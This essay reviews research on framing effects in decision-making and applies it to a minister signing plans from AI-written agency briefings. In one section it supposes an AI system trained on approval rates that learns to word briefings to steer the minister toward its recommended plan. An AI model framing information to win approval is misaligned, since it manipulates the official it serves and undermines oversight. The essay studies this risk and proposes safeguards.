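People choose their words for reasons that readers can often guess. Speakers are more likely to call a glass at the halfway mark "half empty" if it used to be full than if it started out empty. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore infer something about the glass's past that isn't in the literal meaning. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this matters for framing experiments. Two sentences can be logically equivalent, so that one is true whenever the other is, without being information equivalent. They are information equivalent only if the reader can't infer anything relevant from the writer's choice between them.

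Sher and McKenzie tested this idea using descriptions of a research team. An earlier study had shown that people give a team a larger budget if they read that 30 of its 50 projects succeeded than if they read that 20 of the 50 failed. Sher and McKenzie studied how people choose between these wordings. They described a team as either very impressive or very unimpressive and asked people to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes when the team had been described as impressive. A manager who takes "30 successes" as a sign of a good team is therefore drawing a reasonable conclusion. Her beliefs about this team have changed, but she wants the same thing from a team as before.

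If this is right, people who are better at working out what a writer means should be more affected by framing. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, found this with sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which makes boys the standard of comparison. Readers who were better at guessing the writer's beliefs were more likely to conclude that the group used as the standard was naturally better at math. The same happened when the groups were people from Montana and Wyoming, about whom there is no stereotype about math ability. Readers who named the sentences as an influence on their answer were less affected, but only when there was a stereotype to guard against. Likewise, a minister who notices an agency's wording may correct for it only if she already has a reason to distrust it.

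Information leakage explains attribute frames well, but it explains the disease problem much less well because the writer describes both programs in the same terms. It isn't obvious why talk of lives saved should count as advice to choose the sure program over the gamble, and McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) accept in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that nobody has yet shown this. When people judged each option separately, the wording changed their view of the sure option but had little effect on their view of the gamble, which hints that the explanation may still apply. Perhaps readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean more than anyone expected, but don't react that way to a gamble that might save nobody.

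### Can it be reasonable to answer differently?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even if the person choosing knows that both descriptions fit the same act. His example is Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can see the act as obeying Artemis or as murdering his daughter. Each description gives him a genuine reason, and he would understand his situation less well if he ignored either.

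This is a good account of emphasis frames and of conflicts between values. A minister who thinks about a hospital closure first as a saving and then as a broken promise is not making a mistake. But Bermúdez doesn't apply his argument to the disease problem, and it would be hard to do so because lives saved and lives lost are not competing values.

McKenzie and colleagues offer a broader defense, based on incomplete preferences. Suppose a minister gives access to care between two and three times as much weight as savings. A plan that scores 5 on both is better than one that scores 4 on access and 6 on savings, whichever weight in that range she uses. But if the alternative scores 4 on access and 7.5 on savings, the first plan is better at a weight of three and worse at a weight of two, so her values don't settle the choice. If the wording leads her to choose one plan in March and the other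 in April, neither decision conflicts with her values.

This argument defends each decision on its own, but not the sequence in the clinic case, where the minister moved from keeping 200 clinics to the gamble and then to keeping only 190. She may have had no settled view about the gamble, but she certainly preferred 200 clinics to 190. McKenzie and colleagues accept that a rational person with incomplete preferences must sometimes take earlier choices into account. A minister who remembered turning down 200 clinics would have a reason to refuse 190, but an agency that sends each briefing without the history makes the earlier choice harder to remember.

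The evidence only partly supports Tversky and Kahneman's belief that people want their choices not to depend on wording. In two experiments from 1993, only 69 and 47 percent of the people who had switched answers between two versions of the disease problem said afterwards that both versions should get the same answer. In a newer experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, about a fifth of participants switched and, on average, thought it somewhat reasonable to have done so. Reading arguments for and against consistency barely changed their view. This analysis covers only the 53 percent who passed a difficult comprehension question, so it may not reflect what most people think. A minister who sees both clinic briefings side by side might not feel obliged to withdraw either order.

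Yet some choices of this kind are plainly bad for the people who make them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. As prospect theory predicts, most people (73 percent) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite combination, which gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When another group of 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

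None of the three objections explains this result, because the amounts are exact, no values conflict, and it's hard to see what hint people could have taken from the wording. The result also suggests that an agency could mislead a minister without changing a word, by putting the savings in one paper and the cuts in another. She may then approve a combination that she would reject at once if she saw the totals.

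### When does describing become advising?

Suppose the minister reads the "kept" briefing and signs Plan A. If the bend in the value curve explains her choice, the wording gave her a preference for Plan A without giving her any new information. If information leakage explains it, she read the wording as a sign that the agency favored the plan and followed what she took to be its advice. In that case, what she wants for the clinics may not have changed. The auditor can't tell which explanation is right, because she signs Plan A either way.

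Taking hints from wording works well between people because a speaker's words usually depend on the facts. A doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate often does so because the rate is good. The minister can't rely on this when an AI writes her briefing. If the agency's systems fill in a template that always counts clinics kept, the wording carries no information, but she may still take it as encouragement. If the systems have been selected for getting plans approved, the wording will depend on which plan the agency wants her to sign, and every sentence can still be true.

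An AI system that chooses whether to write "200 clinics stay open" or "400 clinics close" is therefore giving advice, even if no one designed it to. It can come closest to a plain description by writing that 200 clinics stay open and 400 close, since framing effects have tended to disappear when the sure option includes both figures. If the minister received only one figure, the auditor should file that sentence with her order and treat it as the agency's recommendation.

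## Are experienced leaders and officials less affected?

Most participants in the framing experiments so far were students or members of the public. Ministers have years of practice at weighing options, and governments recruit officials for their education and experience, so both groups might be less affected than students by a change of wording. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis suggested that experts may be somewhat less susceptible than students. Later experiments on politicians and officials give little support to this idea.

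### Elected politicians

In 2014, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues put the disease problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and later to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. They conclude in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017) that politicians are at least as subject to common anomalies of choice as the people who elect them. According to the appendix, *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, 41 percent of the politicians chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 80 percent did when they were described as deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 percent. The politicians' gap was slightly wider, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

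The effect was strong in Belgium and Canada. In Israel it was only 16 points, but just 29 members took part, too few to tell a weak effect from none.

Psychologists have also suggested that people resist biases better when they expect to justify their decisions. Sheffer and colleagues tested this by making some politicians feel more accountable for their choice. These politicians chose the gamble less often than the others in Belgium (45 percent against 65) and more often in Canada (68 against 52), but neither difference is conclusive.

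In a larger American study with a clearer pattern, *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) gave a modified disease problem to 440 serving local politicians. The wording again changed how much risk they accepted. Reminding them that the decision was public and could affect their next election made them take more risk, but only if they meant to run again. Accountability therefore changed how much risk they took, which is different from making them ignore the wording. This also creates a problem for the auditor, because a minister who takes more risk when an election is on her mind can choose differently from one year to the next even if the plans and their wording stay the same.

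### Development officials

Officials prepare most of the papers that politicians sign, so their reactions matter too. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed staff at the World Bank and at the Department for International Development, the ministry in charge of British foreign aid. They received 2,878 responses, 2,053 of them from the Bank. (The World Bank's *Policy professionals can’t defeat their own biases*, a 2018 brief on the project, gives figures of 4,724 and 1,148 staff, but those are the numbers invited.)

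The survey took place around the time of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. It used the disease problem with 12,000 expected infections, so one version described the sure treatment as saving 4,000 people and the other described it as letting 8,000 die. The staff said which treatment the health authorities should adopt. The risky treatment was chosen by 22 percent in the gains version and 65 percent in the losses version.

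| Who answered | Chose the gamble, lives saved | Chose the gamble, deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the original experiment | 28% | 78% | 50 points |
| Citizens of Belgium, Canada and Israel | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Members of parliament in those countries | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Development officials | 22% | 65% | 43 points |

All of these gaps are larger than the average of 22 to 26 points across studies of similar problems. But many of those studies concerned money or property, and wording tends to have a stronger effect when lives are at stake.

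The two versions for the development staff were not perfectly equivalent, because the gains version didn't state that the people who weren't saved would die. Banuri and colleagues argue that this should have made the gamble look safer in the gains version and so narrowed the gap. They also found no reliable difference between the choices of health specialists, economists or senior staff and those of their colleagues. But that analysis tested only whether these groups took more risk overall, not whether the wording affected them less.

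Security professionals may be no less affected. The title of a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues reports that intelligence agents show larger decision biases than college students.

### Weaker effects with money and jobs

Ministers decide about budgets and jobs more often than about epidemics. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, wrote three economic problems with the same structure as the disease problem. They concerned a bailout of an EU country, an agreement on importing industrial materials, and the jobs at risk when a government opens an industry to competition. In the positive version of each, 70 to 78 percent of people chose the sure option. In the negative version, 35 percent did so for the bailout and about half for the other two. The negative wording therefore produced a majority for the gamble only in the bailout problem, though it reduced a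 clear majority for the sure option to a roughly even split in the other two.

They also repeated an older question about inflation and employment, which involves no gamble. People choose between two policies, one with lower unemployment and higher inflation than the other. One version gives unemployment rates of 5 and 10 percent, and the other gives employment rates of 95 and 90 percent. The gap seems larger in the unemployment version because 10 is twice 5, while 90 is close to 95. In the original 1988 study, 64 percent chose the policy with lower unemployment when they read about unemployment, and 46 percent did when they read about employment. In the repeat, the figures were 53 and 44 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

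Only 127 people completed the survey by Kuehnhanss and colleagues, and about 6 percent of them were public officials. The researchers compared people who had at least five years of university study and some work experience with the other respondents. The survey is therefore better evidence about people with the qualifications that governments look for than about officials.

| Problem | Chose the sure option, more qualified (positive, then negative wording) | Chose the sure option, others (positive, then negative wording) |
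|---|---|---|
| Bailout | 77%, then 25% | 73%, then 45% |
| Trade agreement | 77%, then 41% | 63%, then 59% |
| Jobs | 70%, then 59% | 85%, then 46% |

The more qualified group reacted more strongly to the wording in the first two problems and less strongly in the third. With 59 people in one group and 68 in the other, these differences are too uncertain to show that qualifications make people more susceptible, and they give no sign that qualifications make people less so.

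The smallest effects come from four experiments in Norway. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gave 1,337 people problems suited to their work. Financial advisers at a trade union considered a pension investment, leaders in a local government and a hospital considered layoffs, and a general sample of employees and leaders considered a salary negotiation. Each person answered both the gain and loss versions in random order, rating their preference from 1 (strongly for the safe plan) to 9 (strongly for the risky one).

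All four groups leaned further toward the risky plan in the loss version, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points. That is less than a fifth of the typical spread between people, whereas the large replication of the disease problem found a shift of 0.6 of the spread. On average, every group leaned toward the safe plan under both wordings. Whether people decided for themselves or for a client or colleague made no consistent difference.

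The shifts may have been this small for at least two reasons. The problems concerned money and jobs instead of lives, and people who had just answered one version may have recognized the other and tried to be consistent. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but if the second is right, a minister could reduce the effect simply by asking to see both versions.

### Why experience doesn't cure it

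A minister rarely gets the quick feedback that made people consistent in the market experiments on preference reversals. The feedback she does get may make her less consistent. Mayiwar cites a 2022 study by Dorison and Heller in which people trusted decision makers more, and thought them better leaders, when their choices depended on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. A politician who reacts the same way to "200 of 600 clinics will stay open" and "400 of 600 clinics will close" may look cold. If voters reward leaders for reacting to the wording, a long career could strengthen the habit.

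### How much do the surveys say about real decisions?

The participants read a few sentences about an invented problem and answered within minutes, and nobody's life or job depended on their answers. A minister can send a briefing back with questions and hear from people who oppose it. She also has more at stake, which might make her more careful or, as the results from American local politicians suggest, more willing to gamble.

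Real stakes don't seem to eliminate framing effects. Bütler and Maréchal (2007), cited by Kuehnhanss and colleagues, found one in an actual Swiss referendum. But they studied voters, and I know of no comparable test of ministers' real decisions.

A more important limit for measuring drift is that all of these studies except the Norwegian experiments compared groups of people who each read only one version. They show that the wording changes what politicians or officials choose on average, but not which of them would have chosen differently after reading the other version. An auditor is assessing one minister and can't assume that she responds like the average member of parliament.

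### Seeing the other wording

The political scientist James Druckman found in *Political Preference Formation* (2004) that two remedies reduced the framing effect. One was a counter-frame, which describes the same options in the opposite terms. The other was discussion in groups where some members had read one wording and some the other.

Banuri and colleagues, however, found that discussion did not reduce the framing effect. At an annual retreat for the British department's economists, 81 of them answered the disease problem alone in the morning, then formed 39 pairs in the afternoon, talked it over and answered again. In the morning, those who read about deaths were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the risky treatment than those who read about lives saved. After discussion, the gap was slightly larger.

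The same pairs did better on a question about evidence. In one version, they read that incomes of the poor had risen in 223 districts that raised the minimum wage and fallen in 75. In districts that did not raise it, incomes had risen in 107 and fallen in 21. Incomes thus rose in 75 percent of the districts that raised the wage and 84 percent of those that didn't, although the figure of 223 makes the higher wage look like a success. Accuracy on this task improved by 12 percent after discussion, though some of the gain may have come from doing the task twice.

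The World Bank brief suggests that discussion didn't help with framing "probably because there isn't a right answer". Someone who works out the percentages can show her partner the mistake, but she can't prove that a sure plan is better than a gamble. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because discussion helped Druckman's mixed groups, who also had to choose between options with no right answer.

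A more likely reason is that both economists in a pair had read the same version. Neither could tell the other how the problem looked in the opposite terms unless one of them thought to subtract 4,000 from 12,000. In a mixed group, some members have read each version, so they can discover that both describe the same programs. Whether the descriptions match has a right answer, even if the choice between the programs doesn't.

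The retreat was also too small to support firm conclusions. About 40 people read each version, so a 17-point gap could be due to chance. The afternoon had only about 20 pairs per version, too few to tell whether discussion had halved the effect.

A cabinet that discusses the clinic plans after all its members have read the same "kept" briefing is in the same position as the economists' pairs. It would do better if half its members read the "closed" briefing before the discussion. This takes almost no work, since anyone in the minister's office can restate "200 clinics kept" as "400 clinics closed" without asking the agency.

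Emphasis frames are harder to counter, because readers can't work out by subtraction what a briefing left out. Conversation may still help, judging by the subtitle of Druckman and Nelson's *Framing and Deliberation*, "How Citizens' Conversations Limit Elite Influence". But someone in the conversation has to know the missing facts, and when AI runs an agency, the cabinet may get most of those facts through the agency's own systems.

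Banuri and colleagues recommend assigning a team to argue against major decisions. They also warn that officials are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and using the agenda to steer a meeting. The minister's office should therefore choose the opposing team and decide who reads which version, and the auditor should record whether the minister saw both versions before signing.

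## Can an AI-written briefing change what its reader chooses?

In the framing experiments so far, researchers deliberately worded both versions of a text. An AI system that prepares a briefing works from longer documents, such as field reports and budget tables, and usually nobody tells it which frame to use. The system's framing can change the minister's decision only if the briefing frames the matter differently from those documents and she chooses differently as a result. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

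### How often does a summary change the tone of its source?

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labeled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The rate of framing change is the share of summaries whose label differs from their source's.

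Averaged over six models and both kinds of text, the rate was 26.42 percent. The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gave 21.86 percent because it covered only four models. The two newer models that Alessa and colleagues added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, did worse on the interviews, changing the label of 46 and 42 percent of them, compared with 22 to 26 percent for the original four.

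Few of the changes were reversals. Among the original four models, fewer than 1 percent of interview summaries and 2 to 4 percent of review summaries switched between positive and negative. Most of the other changes were into or out of neutral, and the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral.

A changed label doesn't always mean the summary distorted the review, either. One buyer praised a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by saying she was returning it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentioned the apps as well as the return, and many people would call it fair.

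The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reviewers' own star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it mislabeled 8 percent of sources and, independently, 8 percent of summaries, it would report a change in about 15 percent of cases even if no summary had changed anything. Three of the six models had rates between 14.5 and 16 percent on reviews. The true share of false alarms is probably lower, since a review that is hard to label and its summary may well get the same wrong label, but the lowest rates still deserve little weight. Labeling errors less easily explain the rates above 40 percent for interviews, though the accuracy check covered only product reviews.

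### Do AI systems frame more than human writers?

One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that it never compared the models with people, who also change the tone of what they summarize. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use these models to summarize more text than people could. A minister does need the comparison, because a civil servant would otherwise write her briefing.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared AI summaries of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries written by people. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries from 27 AI systems framed the story, meaning that it pushed one interpretation through emphasis, omission, loaded words or blame. Human experts checked 320 of the summaries by labeling them too. They agreed with 78 percent of the "framed" verdicts but found framing in 16 percent of the summaries that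 the models had judged unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these results to correct their framing rates.

In one example, a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reported that finding, while an AI summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat.

Larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often framed a larger share of stories than the human writers did. People framed about 53 percent of political stories, and nearly all of the more capable models framed more. People framed 31 percent of health and science stories, and many of the larger models exceeded that. Some smaller models framed less than people did, but perhaps only because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation. Since people also frame often, a minister who went back to briefings by civil servants would probably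 still read many framed ones.

Both studies measure tone and emphasis, but not how often a model given both figures writes only that 200 clinics stay open or only that 400 close. They therefore don't show how common equivalence frames are in AI-written text.

### How can framing arise without any intent to steer?

A one-page briefing on 300 pages of reports leaves out almost everything, and whatever rule the system uses to choose which facts to keep will favor some considerations over others. But shortening can't be the only cause of framing. In Pastorino and Moosavi's study, framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, perhaps because a longer text has more room for loaded words. The correlation between length and framing was weak, however.

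Word choice adds a frame even when the facts stay the same. "Scandal" and "finding" can refer to the same event, but a reader may take "scandal" as a sign that the writer knows of some wrongdoing. But a language model may use the word only because it is common in similar news stories.

Models also favor the beginning of a text. Alessa and colleagues cut each source into thirds and scored how closely the summary matched each third in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. They counted a summary as favoring the beginning if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third. On average, 10.12 percent of summaries did so, rising to 24 percent for Gemma's summaries of reviews. Some of this may be good summarizing, since many writers put their main point first. But if a regional health office opens its report with its successes and doesn't mention staff shortages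 until page six, a summary that favors the beginning passes the office's emphasis on to the minister.

Training also affects framing. In Pastorino and Moosavi's study, models framed less often after extra training on the BBC summaries, by 8 to 19 percentage points. Models probably learn some of their framing habits from their training texts. Developers also train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which could teach a model to write agreeable prose if raters enjoy reading it. These studies didn't test that explanation, and it doesn't fit the product reviews well, because the summaries toned down praise more often than they added it.

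### Do readers choose differently?

To find out whether such changes affect decisions, Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy in 84 percent of cases after reading an AI summary and in 52 percent after reading the original review. That gap of 32 percentage points makes a purchase about 60 percent more likely, not "32% more likely" as the paper's abstract puts it. People were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more after reading the summary.

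For this test, the researchers picked extreme cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. The original four models did that to only about 4 percent of reviews. If those summaries raised the purchase rate by 32 percentage points and all the others had no effect, reading summaries instead of reviews would add about 13 purchases per 1,000 decisions. Milder changes in tone may also affect purchases, but this study didn't measure that.

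The summaries were also shorter than the reviews and left out detail, so tone may not explain the whole gap. A third group reading accurate summaries of the same reviews would have shown how much was due to tone. And readers whose summary turned a complaint into praise chose differently because they had been misinformed, which is a simpler problem than the minister's reaction to two accurate descriptions of the same plan.

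*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the minister's situation. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to stress only the benefits or only the harms. The summary was an emphasis frame. It drew only on the twelve results on the same page, so it gave readers no fact that the control group lacked.

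The table shows how far people moved toward the summary's position, as Cohen's d.

| What people reported | After a summary of benefits | After a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| View on restricting it by law or similar policy | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

An effect of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 60th percentile. That is less than half the effect of wording in the large replication of the disease problem (0.60), but these readers were also shown the other side of the argument. The summaries of harms seem to have had a larger effect than the summaries of benefits, though the difference could be due to chance. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than summaries in the middle, but placement had no reliable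 effect on intentions or policy views.

A minister who receives a one-sided summary with the full reports attached is in much the same position as these readers. The attached reports protect her less than they seem to, even if she looks at them.

### Would the reader notice?

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) asked whether readers can tell that an AI system has slanted a text. They used GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 to rewrite one news article about American disaster relief in four ways, combining a neutral or emotional tone with balanced or one-sided arguments. Each version went to 45 people, and another 45 read the original.

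Readers hardly noticed the one-sidedness. On a seven-point scale of how far the arguments favored one side, the original scored 5.33 and the two one-sided versions scored 5.38 and 5.42. Ratings of bias and trustworthiness also barely changed. Readers' emotions did change, mostly in the emotional versions. On a five-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 to as high as 3.36, and anxiety from 2.84 to as high as 3.53.

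The study used one article and 45 people per version, so it could have missed small differences, and participants didn't have to make a decision. But its results don't support the hope that a minister would spot a slanted briefing by its feel. Telling readers afterwards that AI had modified the article didn't help much. The abstract describes a modest improvement, but the results section reports a small fall in trust (d = 0.21) whatever the article's style, which wouldn't help a reader tell a balanced text from a slanted one.

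### Would a minister react like these readers?

None of these studies tested ministers, executives or military officers reading AI-written briefings. Their participants were members of the public who read about products, food or news, and their answers had no consequences. Experience gave politicians little protection against framing in the disease problem, so it would be optimistic to assume that it protects them when they read a briefing.

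Xu and colleagues found that the summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject and on people who trusted AI. A minister who runs her department through AI systems probably trusts them, and she most needs briefings on subjects she knows little about. But she can ask questions, and she has officials who may disagree with the summary.

She would also read hundreds of briefings from the same systems, whereas each participant took part in a single session. We can't tell from these experiments whether she would learn the systems' tendencies and correct for them, or whether the small effects would add up.

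Another limitation is that most of the models in the summary studies, including GPT-3.5 and the Llama 3 models, are old or small by 2026 standards. More capable models may follow their sources more closely, but the little evidence on newer models suggests otherwise. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 changed the tone of interviews more often than their predecessors did.

### Can the framing be removed?

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 fixes. Some changed the instructions to the model, and others changed how it processed the source or selected words. According to UC San Diego's account, none worked in every case. The table gives results for the Llama-3-8B model on product reviews, where lower is better in both columns.

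| Fix | Summaries that changed the tone | Summaries that leaned on the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Summarize each third separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Tell the model to avoid bias | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences | 21.2% | 11.5% |

The most successful fix for tone reduced the number of summaries that changed it by nine in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The same fix more than doubled the share of summaries that favoured the start of their sources. It would also suit briefings poorly, because a system that avoids negative words will have trouble telling a minister that a plan is failing. Telling the model to avoid bias did slightly better on interviews, where it cut changes of tone from 21.9 to 21.0 percent. All five fixes did make the summaries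 match their sources more closely overall.

Extra training on human summaries seems more promising, judging by the drop in Pastorino and Moosavi's study, though they measured framing differently. An agency could train its system on briefings by careful civil servants, but the system would probably pick up those writers' framing habits too.

### What if the system is rewarded for approval?

The framing in these summaries mostly had no consistent purpose. Some summaries made the interviews sound more negative and others less negative, so part of the effect would cancel out over many briefings. That would change if the agency trained its system to get plans approved.

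Suppose the system describes half of its plans by what they keep and half by what they close. If ministers respond like the average participant in studies of the disease problem, they choose the safe plan 63 percent of the time after the first wording and 41 percent after the second, or 52 percent overall. Now suppose the agency rewards the system whenever a minister signs the plan it recommends. When the system recommends the safe plan, the "kept" wording earns the reward more often, so training makes that wording more common and approval rises from 52 toward 63 percent. When it recommends the gamble, training makes the "closed" wording more common, and approval rises from 48 toward 59 percent.

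A reward that isn't based on approval could have a similar effect, for example one that scores briefings by how few questions come back from the minister's office. The agency would seem to the auditor to be improving, because the minister would sign more of its plans and send fewer back.

None of these studies trained a system this way. The nearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, whose system was directly instructed to write one-sided summaries. These swayed readers who had balanced evidence on the same page. An agency can reduce the risk by keeping approval out of the score and having people with no stake in the plan judge each briefing against its sources. The auditor should ask for the scoring rule along with the briefings, since the effect of a reward may be impossible to see in any single briefing.

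## Is there a preference before the choice?

When an agency trains its system to win approvals, the wording of its briefings pulls the minister toward the agency's plans. If she already preferred the gamble and the "kept" wording led her to sign the sure plan, the wording overrode a preference that an auditor might still recover. But she may have had no preference about the clinics until she read the briefing, in which case the auditor has no earlier preference to recover. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about which case is usual.

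### Built for the occasion

Slovic argues that people don't read their preferences off a "master list" when a decision is important, complex and unfamiliar, such as a change of career or a surgical treatment. To explain how they choose, he draws on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, whose "adaptive decision maker" knows several strategies and picks one to suit the task. A minister with two plans and a free afternoon may weigh everything she cares about. With eight plans and ten minutes, she may strike out every plan above a certain cost, or take the one that does best on the attribute she thinks matters most. These strategies can lead her to different plans, so her preference depends on her deadline and the number of options as well as on her values.

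The best argument for this view is that people's inconsistencies are too predictable to be mistakes in consulting a fixed list of preferences. As with the bets, researchers who know which cues a question contains can often predict which way the answers will shift. Slovic describes an experiment comparing better air quality with an upgraded computer, in which 41 percent of people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. People have a nobler reason to choose clean air, but when they set a price, a better computer reminds them of what shops charge.

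Slovic and two colleagues concluded that people who survey the public about the value of the environment should work as architects, helping respondents build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw that this makes medical decisions harder. If patients form their preferences while a doctor informs them, she can't simply supply the facts and leave the decision to the patient, because how she presents the facts helps shape the decision. MacLean thought doctors should use this influence consciously and avoid dominating the patient. An agency that briefs a minister has the same kind of influence, and it may want a particular answer.

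### Firm on some matters, mixed on others

In a 1991 article on asking people about their values, subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a spectrum. At one end, people have an answer ready for any clearly worded question. At the other, they hold only a few basic values and have to work out everything else from those, perhaps differently each time.

Fischhoff argued that people are more likely to have firm values on familiar matters whose consequences they have lived through, especially if few considerations are involved. A minister probably knows how much she minds a ten-minute wait for a train, but she is much less likely to know whether she would prefer 200 clinics for certain or a one-third chance of 600. This would explain why both sides have good evidence, since many of the experiments that show unstable preferences use imaginary diseases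 and odd gambles.

The political scientist John Zaller wanted to explain why many people give different answers to the same survey question a few months apart, even when little has happened. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people carry many considerations about an issue, some of them contradictory, and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment.

Suppose a minister has ten considerations about merging two hospitals, six in favor and four against. When someone asks her view, three of them come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. At least two of the three are against in 40 of the 120 possible combinations, so she will oppose the merger one time in three, though nothing about her views has changed. Now suppose the briefing opens with one of the four objections, so she is certain to think of it. At least one of the other two is also against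 in 21 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance that she opposes the merger rises from 33 to 58 percent.

On Zaller's view, the minister does have something an auditor could measure before the decision, namely the balance of six to four. One answer wouldn't reveal it, so the auditor would need many, given after different prompts. Even a long series would be misleading if the agency always opened with the same objection.

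### Found through practice, or there all along

Economists have tended to look for stable preferences in what people do after practice. Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, points out that economists mostly want to understand groups, such as markets and committees, rather than individual minds. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people act impulsively in an unfamiliar setting, then learn what they want through practice and feedback. The best evidence for it is that preference reversals became rarer in the repeated auctions. If each question created its own preference, there would be no obvious reason for practice to make the answers agree.

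However, people could learn to give consistent answers without discovering a preference they already had. The auctions therefore can't show that people started with the preferences they ended with.

In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson (2007) argues that some preferences exist before any practice. He accepts that people often construct preferences, but he thinks much of the evidence has a narrower explanation, which is that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs and so rely on whatever comparison is available. He also objects that some well-known demonstrations used unusual tasks that made construction likely. He argues that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on context and can even concern things that don't exist yet. These show most clearly when someone experiences the thing itself, as when Simonson tried a pillow and liked it immediately.

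Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, mostly agree with him but prefer to speak of dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet food, and this becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli the first time she tastes both. They cite a formula by Amos Tversky and Simonson that allows for both kinds of preference:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

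Here v(x) is the value a person gives to option x on its own, and g(x, S) is what the surrounding set of options S adds or takes away. θ sets how much g counts. If θ is zero, the minister values a plan the same whatever else the agency lists. The larger θ is, the more the agency can change her choice by adding or removing other plans. Much of the dispute is about how large θ is for different kinds of decision. But an observer sees only which option the person picks, and Kivetz and colleagues admit it is currently hard to test whether an inherent or a constructed preference produced a particular choice.

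In *Preference construction and preference stability*, their reply to Simonson, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) say that his notion of an inherent preference is unclear, and that constructed preferences can still be stable. For example, a minister with no stored preference who always applies the same strategy to the same kind of briefing will decide consistently, as long as the agency doesn't change the layout.

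### Nothing beneath the surface

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater takes the most radical position, denying that people have a hidden store of beliefs, motives and values. He argues that they improvise each answer, so fluently that they think they are looking it up. He thinks people are consistent because they draw on memories of earlier answers when they form new ones, much as judges follow precedent.

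Chater's best argument is that people readily explain choices they never made, as the experiments on swapped choices below show. But precedents exist before the next choice. A minister's twenty years of decisions protecting rural clinics would help an auditor predict her next one, whether or not they reflect an underlying preference. For the auditor, the practical question dividing Chater and Simonson is where the pattern came from. If it grew out of precedents, the agency may have influenced it by writing the briefings for the first few decisions.

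### Can an arbitrary number set the level?

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested how considering a meaningless number first affects what people say they will pay. They showed students six products and asked each student whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, and some of the answers led to real purchases. The table compares students whose digits were in the lowest fifth with those in the highest fifth.

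| Product | Average price, lowest fifth | Average price, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
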